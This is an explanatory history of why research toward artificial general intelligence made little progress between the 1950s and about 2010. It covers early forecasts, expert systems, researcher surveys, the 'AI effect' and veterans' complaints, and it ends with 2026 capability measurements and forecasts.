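# Why decades of research toward artificial general intelligence produced little, and what became of the narrow AI companies of the 1990s

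## What general and narrow AI mean, and how the field developed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do work that takes intelligence when a person does it. The field began in the mid-1950s, and its name has covered two aims. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of human mental work. Narrow AI is a system for one kind of task, such as scheduling deliveries, recognising speech or spotting a fraudulent card payment. From the 1950s to about 2010, researchers built many useful narrow systems and no general one, while computers became far faster and cheaper.

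Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, distinguish narrow from general AI by whose intelligence solves the problem. In a narrow system, the programmer works out the solution and the machine only carries it out. A general system would have to find solutions itself, in fields its makers never considered. Wang and Goertzel similarly describe AGI as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. The distinction has little to do with how difficult a task is. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did something very few people can do, but it was narrow because its engineers had worked out in advance how it should choose a move, and it could do nothing else.

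Generality comes in degrees, and Goertzel concedes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that no real system will ever be totally general. The threshold for general AI is therefore imprecise, but no system before 2010 came close enough to it for the imprecision to matter.

### An old goal with a new name

The general aim came first. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month, ten-person study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included language, abstraction, creativity, self-improvement and networks of artificial neurons, but no commercial applications. Voss and Jovanović write that McCarthy expected to reach the goal within a few months, but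 the proposal's four signatories hoped only for a significant advance on one or more of the problems in a summer.

They also wrote that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Fifty years later, people were still arguing about whether hardware or software was the main obstacle.

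The name AGI came much later. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. By his account, Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Voss and Jovanović credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly. Goertzel later learned that a researcher named Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on technology and its risks.

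Goertzel avoided the existing term "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to programs like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The word "general" alludes to psychology, where, as Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* explains, "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, is an established concept.

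In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) said they were naming a body of work that had never had a name. Their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, classed the vast bulk of the field as "narrow AI", including work on chess, medical diagnosis and theorem-proving. They were advocates with an interest in looking like a neglected minority. Still, it is telling that anyone who wanted to work on the aim of 1955 now needed a new word for it.

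### Rules, learning and neural networks

For the first few decades most researchers practised symbolic AI, which works by manipulating explicit symbols, rules and logic that people write. Its best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules from human specialists to one field. A toy expert system for heating engineers might have three rules:

1. If the pump is running and the radiators are cold, then the water is not circulating.
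2. If the water is not circulating and the pressure gauge reads low, then the system has lost water.
3. If the system has lost water and no radiator is wet, then look for a leak under the floor.

Separate software, the inference engine, applies these rules and contains nothing about heating. Suppose the engineer types in four facts: pump running, radiators cold, gauge low, no radiator wet. The engine searches for a rule whose conditions all match, finds rule 1, and adds "the water is not circulating" to the list of facts. Rule 2 then matches, then rule 3, and the program prints its advice about the floor. This is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as a leak under the floor, and works back through the rules to see which facts that conclusion would require.

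Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls the separation of rules from engine a key aspect of expert systems. Replacing the heating rules with rules about mineral deposits lets the same engine serve a geologist. The separation also allowed several companies in the 1980s to sell shells, which are expert systems without rules, to customers who would add their own.

The toy program has no rule about broken gauges, so if the gauge breaks, it will send somebody to pull up a sound floor. An engineer would tap the glass to check the gauge. To get that behaviour from the program, somebody has to think of the case, persuade a specialist to state a rule for it, check the new rule against the old ones, and revise them all when the manufacturer changes the pump. The effort this takes is called the knowledge bottleneck. Much of the missing knowledge is common-sense knowledge, the everyday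 facts people take for granted, such as that hot coffee burns, and specialists seldom think to mention it.

Machine learning sets a program's behaviour from data rather than hand-written rules. A learning program given ten thousand old repair records, each with the symptoms and the fault the engineer found, adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses fit the records. If broken gauges turn up often enough, the numbers will reflect them without anybody writing a rule. This requires having the records and a computer fast enough to process them.

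A neural network is a machine-learning model made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection strengths, adds the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the strengths in small steps to reduce the network's error.

A single unit cannot compute even some simple functions. Say it switches on when *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t*, where the *x*'s are inputs of 0 or 1, the *w*'s are strengths and *t* is the threshold. We want it on only when exactly one input is 1, a function that logicians call "exclusive or". It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* is at least 0. It must switch on for either input alone, so *w₁* and *w₂* each exceed *t*. But then *w₁ + w₂* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so no choice of strengths can keep the unit off when both inputs are 1.

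Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, and Seymour Papert published this kind of result in 1969, and Senator reports that researchers largely abandoned such networks afterwards. Adding a layer of units between input and output solves the problem if there is a way to train it. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. A large language model is a very big network of this kind that learns from text, initially by predicting what comes next.

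### A short timeline

An AI winter is a period when money for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Senator counts two of them and divides the history roughly as follows.

| Years | Events |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop founds the field. Early work relies on logic. |
| 1966–1973 | An American report (ALPAC) judges machine translation a failure. Minsky and Papert publish the limits of simple neural networks. The Lighthill report in Britain marks the turn against AI. |
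| Mid-1970s to 1980 | First AI winter, on Senator's count. |
| 1980s | Expert-system boom, with commercial investment of around $1 billion in 1985. Firms sell shells and Lisp machines, workstations for running Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The American and Japanese governments pay for large programmes. |
| Late 1980s to mid-1990s | AI winter. Research money favours specific applications. Statistical learning starts to emerge from the laboratories. |
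| 1997–1998 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov. Google changes web search with its PageRank algorithm. |
| 2000s | Data mining, recommendation and fraud detection spread through business. |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 2012 | Deep learning breaks through in computer vision. |
| 2017 onward | The transformer, a new network design, opens the way to large language models. |

Whether AI had a winter in the 1970s is disputed. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the research community grew steadily through the decade despite prominent sceptics, and that the real winter came only when a government-funded bubble burst in the late 1980s. Both accounts could be partly right, since some laboratories can lose their grants after a hostile report while the field as a whole keeps growing. A shortage of money is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress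 toward general AI if the field had one winter in fifty years rather than two.

The turn to statistics is also hard to date. Voss and Jovanović use a scheme from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which hand-written rules dominated until about 2010 and a wave of machine learning began around 2012. That looks too late for research. A later column in Communications of the ACM agrees that the dominant methods of the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, but describes a shift to probabilistic methods that neural networks did not initially drive. Conference programmes also suggest an earlier change. Senator finds "knowledge acquisition" as a category at the main American AI conference for the first time in 1986, with four papers, and by 1987 the organisers had grouped it with machine learning. Some researchers were evidently looking for an alternative to writing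 rules by hand before the boom ended.

### What needs explaining

The founders of AI set out to build a system with general ability and hoped for a significant advance in a single summer, but nobody built such a system between 1956 and about 2010. Over the same years, computing went from a few room-sized machines to mobile phones and a worldwide network. AI contributed to that progress through search, recommendation and fraud detection.

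A good explanation also has to account for the field's progress after 2012. Whatever had held the field back must have eased, or researchers must have found a way around it.

The description "no system is general" does not fit AI in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by their time horizon, a measure that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error. By November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in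 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly software, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Mathematics moved as fast. That same month, the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Claude is a general-purpose language model, whereas researchers in the 1980s would have expected to write a special program for this work.

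Gaps remain, mostly where nobody can check an answer automatically. METR's staff had models design new tests for AI systems and judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a trial of six leading models on the work of the research group Epoch AI, in which none met the standard the group sets for employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Whether such systems count as AGI depends partly on how one defines the term, but they are far more general than anything from the slow decades, so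 they can be used to test the old explanations for the lack of progress.

### The competing explanations

Comparing forecasts from the period with results can show how large the shortfall was. Researchers and historians have offered seven main explanations for it. Several could be true at once, and some may be consequences of others.

- Computers were too slow and had too little memory. Experiments can get at this, by running old methods on modern machines or by measuring how ability grows with computing power.
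- There was too little data. Learning programs need examples, and before the Web few existed in digital form. The test is to vary the data while holding the machine and the method fixed.
- The methods were wrong, and no amount of computing would have carried hand-written rules to general ability. The histories of the long projects that aimed at general intelligence bear on this most directly.
- Money came and went, so teams broke up before they could finish anything. Government budgets show how much there was and when it stopped.
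- Universities rewarded the wrong work. Voss and Jovanović complain that academics have reason to publish rather than to develop, and to beat existing benchmarks rather than change them. Here the evidence is mostly what researchers themselves said, including those who had grievances.
- Commercial narrow AI drew off the effort, because a customer will pay for a fraud detector and not for a step toward a thinking machine. Company histories show who did what, and for whom.
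- The Internet took the people. In the 1990s AI researchers could move into software agents (programs that act for a user over a network, for example by comparing prices) or into distributed computing, which runs one application across many networked computers. Individual careers can show how many went, and whether they had been working on general intelligence before they left.

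## How slow progress was, measured by forecasts and by other computing fields

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 set no date for a machine with general intelligence, but dated forecasts soon followed. The economist Herbert Simon made several on 14 November 1957, in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that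 most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. He also warned that successful programs were "still very few".

The last two predictions are too vague to score. The table sets the first two beside other dated forecasts from the period.

| Made in | By | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
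| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
| 1960 | Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a geometry program | Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed by decades |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Still not true in 2026 |
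| 1962 | I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker | A machine bright enough to design better machines sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | Nobody had such a machine |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | No general system by 2010 |

Muehlhauser (2016), an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, checked many of these statements in their original context and found that popular accounts often exaggerate them. His main example is Simon's claim of 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had general intelligence in mind, because Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as handling rough and unpredictable surroundings. But comparative advantage depends on relative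 cost, so people would keep some jobs even if machines were better at all of them. Simon did mean that machines would be able to do everything. He repeated the claim in a 1965 book, which is probably why American Heritage (2001) gives the deadline as 1985.

Muehlhauser is more convincing about the most extravagant quotation of the period. A 1970 *Life* magazine article quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable elsewhere. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes the Stanford robot Shakey as nearly fit to explore the moon alone, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky's undisputed statements were also too optimistic. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which had not happened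 when he died in 2016.

The forecast dates also moved later as they came closer. In 1962, Good guessed that the goal would be reached in 1978. By 1970, his guess was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first.

### Why the forecasts failed, and who doubted them

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked Simon's predictions two years before their deadline, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He found that the chess program written by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Gelernter's geometry program had proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. A leading cyberneticist had praised the proof as one that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed, but Pappus had published it around 300 AD.

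Dreyfus saw early, dramatic success followed by sudden difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought the best explanation came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation. The first researchers quickly solved many problems and concluded that a working system was near, but they had solved the easy ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Even an honest extrapolation from the early rate of progress would have been badly wrong.

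Dreyfus attributed the difficulty to three things people could do and programs of the time could not: keep a vague awareness of what lies outside the focus of attention, tell what is essential from what is incidental, and tolerate ambiguity without listing every possible reading. He concluded that further progress on the harder kinds of task would need computers "of an entirely different sort". Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus to be out of his depth, but concluded that he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer running symbolic AI. Today's language models run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong if taken literally, but he was right about the symbolic programs that Muehlhauser thinks he meant.

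Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four who signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for optimism and told McCarthy he was "not at all converted". In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near AI, were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% chose twenty years or less, 32% chose twenty to fifty, and 42% chose more than fifty. The last group was the most accurate, since computers had not reached that level by 2022.

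The founders' forecasts were not the consensus of the field, and surprisingly few of them exist. Muehlhauser sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI by who had made them, and only 5 came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who gathered the forecasts worked with an institute co-founded by a member of the mailing-list circle, and they may have missed forecasts made elsewhere. They found only three made between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power.

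Until about 1973, a few famous AI researchers said success was about twenty years away. Most of the field then stopped giving dates, which undercuts the joke that researchers have always made that prediction. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems that could make money, not about general intelligence. The forecasts show how badly the founders misjudged the problem, but they are much weaker evidence of what researchers expected in the 1980s and 1990s.

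### Researchers' estimates of how far they had come

Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, asked about past progress, which people can judge better than the future. In 2012 he returned to an AI conference after two decades away and asked people with twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that the first few answers agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He kept asking people he met until 2017.

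Most of the later answers were as low or lower. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robots grasping objects. Claire Cardie gave the highest figure for an unsolved field, 20% for language. Two researchers in constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as fitting classes into a timetable, said their programs had passed human level twenty years earlier. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 was a system that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true.

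AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned these answers into dates. If a field covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years at that rate. Since 20 of those years had already passed, Mitchell's 2012 answer implies another 380, which puts human-level AI in 2392. That is also the median date for the whole survey.

Hanson's estimate rests on about 15 people he happened to meet, and it assumes that progress never changes speed. In a larger 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers, who didn't need twenty years' experience to take part, answered a similar question. The same arithmetic on 107 of their answers gave a median of 2056. Most of the gap seems to come from experience, since newer researchers had mostly seen the recent, faster progress. Answers from researchers with under ten years in their subfield implied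 a wait of 24 years from 2020, while those from the eight with twenty years or more implied 142.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists four people in Hanson's survey who saw progress speeding up. Three of them, all veterans of the field, told him in 2015 and 2016 that the change had come only in the previous two to five years. That puts it between about 2011 and 2013, when deep learning broke through.

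The survey was a poor forecast. Cardie's estimate of 20% implied human-level language around 2093, but general-purpose language models had made much of that progress within a decade. The survey is more reliable as a description of the twenty years before 2012, because the respondents had seen that period from inside the field and had no obvious reason to understate progress in their own subfields. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that researchers at the time also expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, which is hard to reconcile with 5 or 10% progress in twenty years. Either they expected progress to accelerate sharply or they had not compared the two beliefs.

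### Other computing fields over the same years

Forecasts of computer hardware were much more accurate. In a blog post at the end of 2009, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and predicted about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. Frontier, an American supercomputer, passed that mark in 2022, about two years later than Legg predicted, whereas Simon's forecast was off by thirty years.

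Computers became fast enough to test some early hopes directly. In 1961 Minsky said it "still remains possible", though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times faster than that machine. That is about 21 doublings in sixty years.

Other computing fields also measured their progress in numbers. In networking, the first lines of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, carried about 50,000 bits per second in 1969, and the main American research network carried 45 million by 1992. Database companies competed on transactions per minute and the cost of each, using standard tests that an industry council had maintained since the late 1980s. Graphics firms counted the polygons a chip could draw each second.

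Customers would pay for every one of these steps. A bank that could process twice as many payments this year would want to double its capacity again next year, and its purchase helped fund the next machine. Research toward general intelligence had no such series of products to sell along the way. American Heritage describes researchers in the 1970s failing to make a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old. A program that understood as much as a two-year-old would have been a major advance, but no bank would have bought it.

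The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect. Simon and Newell divided problems into well-structured ones, which people can state in numbers and solve by known methods, and ill-structured ones, which include most of what a manager decides. Storing records and moving bits are well-structured problems, and an engineer can tell at once whether a new version is better. The founders of AI had deliberately chosen ill-structured problems. Progress was also slow on ill-structured problems elsewhere in computing, such as software development. In 1986 the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, and few of his colleagues claimed to have seen one.

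AI could improve much as hardware did when it had a clear goal. Peter Norvig of Google told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. AI fell short in generality, which nobody knew how to measure.

### Chess and the "AI effect"

People tend to stop calling a problem AI once a machine has solved it. This habit, known as the "AI effect", makes the field's record look worse by removing its successes but not its failures.

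Muehlhauser documents that many early researchers believed a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967 with programs still playing weakly. Faster machines and better search improved them until Deep Blue won its match in 1997. Four years later, American Heritage reported that most people had come to see the match as proof only that chess "could be reduced to a mass of complex calculations".

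Some of this was unfair to the engineers, who had fully met a forty-year-old challenge. But the public had good reason to think less of chess as a test of general intelligence after 1997. The founders had cared about chess because they hypothesized that the principles behind good play would carry over to everything else. Deep Blue, which played superbly but could do nothing else, refuted that hypothesis.

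Hanson worded his question to avoid a bias in the opposite direction. Looking back, researchers can always define a field around whatever worked, so he asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. The effect still affects the arithmetic. When AI Impacts extrapolated from the 2016 survey, it left out 4 of 111 answers because they reported that a subfield had already covered the whole distance, which left no remaining time to estimate. The true share of solved problems is surely higher, because researchers move on from a finished subfield and nobody then surveys them about it.

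The AI effect therefore explains much of the field's poor reputation for narrow work. By 2001, as American Heritage noted, reading machines for the blind, speech recognition, fraud detection and factory scheduling were all in use, but people only "sometimes" called them AI. Counting them as AI doesn't show progress toward general intelligence, since none of them could do another's job.

### The forecasts of 2026

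In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for ten years. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he put the most likely year at 2025 and the mean at 2028, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

Sixteen years later, Legg's forecast had barely changed. In December 2025 he put the chance of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, at 50 percent by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected "full AGI", which would include feats such as inventing new scientific theories, three to six years after that. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in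 September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the estimate and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done.

Minimal AGI may be a lower bar than the one Legg set in 2009, which could partly explain why his forecast has changed so little. Even so, his present timetable puts full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, within his original range. Good's predicted date moved two years later for every year that passed, while Legg's has barely changed and is now close.

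Other forecasts have moved closer. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two to three years away in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He admitted that some of his urgency was meant to make governments pay attention. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, expects no AGI this decade. Hassabis's own definition requires everything a human mind can do, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and Marcus thinks today's systems are nowhere near meeting it.

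The largest recent forecast is more cautious than those of either DeepMind founder. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a panel in April and May about an AGI that could beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, said 2047. Much of the gap of about twenty years between these dates and Legg's comes from the definitions, since few people perform at the 90th percentile in even one profession.

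The wording also lets the AI effect influence the forecasts again. The panel was forecasting its own future agreement, so members who expect their colleagues to keep raising the standard should give a later date. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a related problem in an earlier round. The Institute had asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each of several scenarios, then reported the average answer as the chance of that scenario. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid progress" has not given rapid progress a 23% chance.

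Unlike the founders, the 2026 panel underestimated progress on a measurable question, which was how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best system managed tasks of about an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

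## What AI researchers said was holding them back

In March 2006 Douglas Lenat gave a talk at Stanford about what had happened to AI. He described his audience as a mix of active researchers and former ones who had aged, reformed or given up. Lenat had been building Cyc, a very large store of common-sense knowledge, since 1984. *The Voice of the Turtle*, the article he based on the talk, gives a "top-10 list" of factors that had delayed a true general AI. His complaints concerned academic incentives, funding, toy problems that never grew into real ones, customers who settled for less, and machines without common sense. He asked readers to treat the article as a record of a discussion with friends and not as scholarship.

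Other veterans made the same complaints and gave examples from their own laboratories. The most detailed came from Marvin Minsky; Roger Schank, who worked on language at Yale and then Northwestern; the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks; and Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur who has worked on general AI for more than twenty years.

### Toy problems

Schank (1991) wrote in *Where's the AI?* that until venture capital arrived in the early 1980s, almost every AI program was a PhD thesis that "proved" its idea on a few examples. Once the student graduated, no one was responsible for finishing the program.

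Schank's favourite example was SHRDLU, a 1972 program by Terry Winograd that obeyed typed English commands about a simulated table of blocks. It worked on 31 examples, and intelligent people claimed that it had solved the problem of natural language. Schank pointed out that a programmer could match 31 sentences to 31 actions in a day. The only reason to prefer SHRDLU to such a program was the belief that its method would also work on the next thousand sentences, which Schank didn't share.

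He wrote that in real subjects a program for fifty examples is more than ten times as big as a program for five, although outsiders imagine it is about the same size or perhaps twice as big. This is partly because rules interact. Five rules form 10 pairs that might conflict, while fifty rules form 1,225.

Schank learned this from his own work. In 1976 his students wrote SAM, which slowly read a few newspaper stories and answered questions about them. Its 1978 successor, FRUMP, skimmed stories for the gist and could handle about 75% of those on the fifty or so subjects it covered. The Defense Department branch that had funded FRUMP then wanted to use it. Schank hired people to type in more knowledge, but after a year the program was only slightly more robust and the sponsor was annoyed.

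Schank later founded a company that built ATRANS, a program that read messages about international bank transfers. It covered one subject, where FRUMP had covered fifty. ATRANS worked, and banks used it, but it took about thirty man-years to build, on top of the work that had gone into SAM and FRUMP. Programmers who had joined to do AI spent their time on the abbreviations of bank names. This is probably the most credible part of Schank's testimony, because he was describing the limits of his own programs.

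### Students, professors and funders

A doctoral student has a few years to produce a new idea that one person can demonstrate. Extending somebody else's program from 31 sentences to 3,000 would use up those years without producing one, so it makes more sense to start another small program. Schank complained in 1991 that the field kept producing researchers instead of builders, and that each new PhD wanted to solve some small problem for the benefit of a "mythical program that no one will ever write".

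Voss and Jovanović describe a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems. An early general system would do very badly on existing benchmarks, just as a bright toddler would do worse than a pocket calculator on an arithmetic test. A researcher with such a system would have nothing to publish, while a colleague who tuned a specialised program could report a gain every year.

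They also say that only a tiny number of the field's tens of thousands of researchers work directly on AGI. They count only work that is an identified step in a detailed overall plan for building it, which assumes that somebody already knows the right plan. Their count excludes all research on generative AI, which went on to produce the most general systems anyone has built, so the number is low partly because of their own theory of how to build AGI.

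Minsky thought the shortage of researchers began with a shortage of academic jobs. In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2010), he said that almost all his students from the 1950s to the 1970s became professors, and that almost none did afterwards. American universities had stopped growing, and professors were living longer and not retiring. In a January 2011 video interview, *Losing students to lucrative careers*, he said the ablest students had little choice but to join a law firm or a bank, or do something else that would make money within a year. He wanted a way to give them five or ten years to work on "the most promising long shots".

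Minsky said in *The opportunities for research within Artificial Intelligence* that by 2011 a young person whose idea might take forty years to produce results found it almost impossible to get support. He had earlier complained to Discover magazine that government agencies wanted to know exactly what a researcher would do in each month of a contract, whereas the National Science Foundation had once been able to fund people. His own start had been easier. Around 1950 he asked the psychologist George Miller how to pay for a learning machine, and Miller found the money within a few weeks. *Smart Machines* (Minsky, 1996) describes the machine, which used about four hundred vacuum tubes to simulate a rat learning its way through a maze.

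Minsky was comparing the start of his own very successful career with the prospects of strangers sixty years later. In the 1960s he ran one of the three main AI laboratories, each with ten or fifteen people, and a researcher outside them might remember the decade less fondly. He also gave the 2011 interview in the aftermath of a financial crisis, which he mentions. His account of where his own students went is better evidence, since he knew them.

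He also complained that researchers followed fashions. He told NOVA that each researcher had one method, such as statistics, simulated evolution or formal logic, and tried to show that it could solve every problem. He called this "a disease that has spread through my profession". In the 1980s the fashion was for rules. He estimated for Discover that 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks, 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction, several thousand on common-sense logic, and three or four on reasoning by analogy, which he thought was how people actually solve problems. These numbers were guesses, but the imbalance he described was real.

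### Customers who settled for less

Schank wrote that when investors discovered expert systems, they wanted companies that made one product and sold it 100,000 times. AI researchers knew how to build a custom program for one customer's problem, but doing so brought them little closer to solving the next customer's. So investors asked for shells, the simple software that applied an expert system's rules. Schank thought this left out the only part that had ever been AI, which was studying a field and finding out how its experts reason. Buyers had to do that difficult part themselves.

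In 2011 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni blamed "a curious lack of ambition and imagination" for the fact that search engines still returned pages instead of answers. Around 1960 a program at MIT called Baseball could already answer typed questions about a single season, such as who beat the Red Sox on a given day. In *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, Hayes (2012) asked a question-answering system from Etzioni's own group who had defeated the Red Sox. It listed 59 entries, but found nothing when he added the date 5 July 1960. An ordinary keyword search led him to the answer, which was the Orioles, 9 to 4.

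Hayes concluded that question answering was slow to arrive because keyword search already worked so well. Users did the understanding themselves and hardly noticed the effort. Customers were sensible to settle for that, and a company selling real language understanding would have had to beat a free service that was already good enough.

### Common sense and the retreat into subproblems

Minsky's standard example of the common sense that machines lacked was that you can pull something with a string but can't push it. In 2010 he knew of no machine that could answer a question that depended on this fact. Such knowledge is also hard to write down as rules. A rule that people dislike getting wet explains why they carry umbrellas but not why they take showers. Minsky guessed that a person has perhaps 50 million small pieces of such knowledge, and some unknown way of finding the five or ten that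 matter at a given moment. By about 2007 Lenat's project had, in Minsky's words, "a couple of million". If the two kinds of item are comparable, that is about 4% of Minsky's estimate after more than twenty years of work.

Minsky told Discover that AI had gone backwards. He said early programs could do logic proofs and calculus, but no program could handle the stories in a first-grade reader.

Marvin Minsky said the field had split into separate specialties. Chess programs couldn't recognise text, recognition programs couldn't prove theorems, and in the mid-1990s it was still almost impossible to get two AI programs to work together. He and Seymour Papert had run into this problem in the 1960s, when they built a robot that used a camera to guide its hand. One researcher wrote a program to find the edges of objects, but it failed when edges were hidden or faint. Another might write one to classify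 surfaces by texture, but that also failed too often. Combining several methods made the robot more robust, though never reliable. Minsky recalled that this seemed "almost immoral" to programmers, who had been trained to find one good method and remove its bugs.

Brooks made the most direct complaint about specialisation. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, he wrote that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more and that "we see a retreat into specialized subproblems" instead (the passage is reprinted in a retrospective of the same name). The remaining dreamers, he wrote, felt that the pieces would one day fit together, but he thought people understood intelligence too poorly to know how to divide it.

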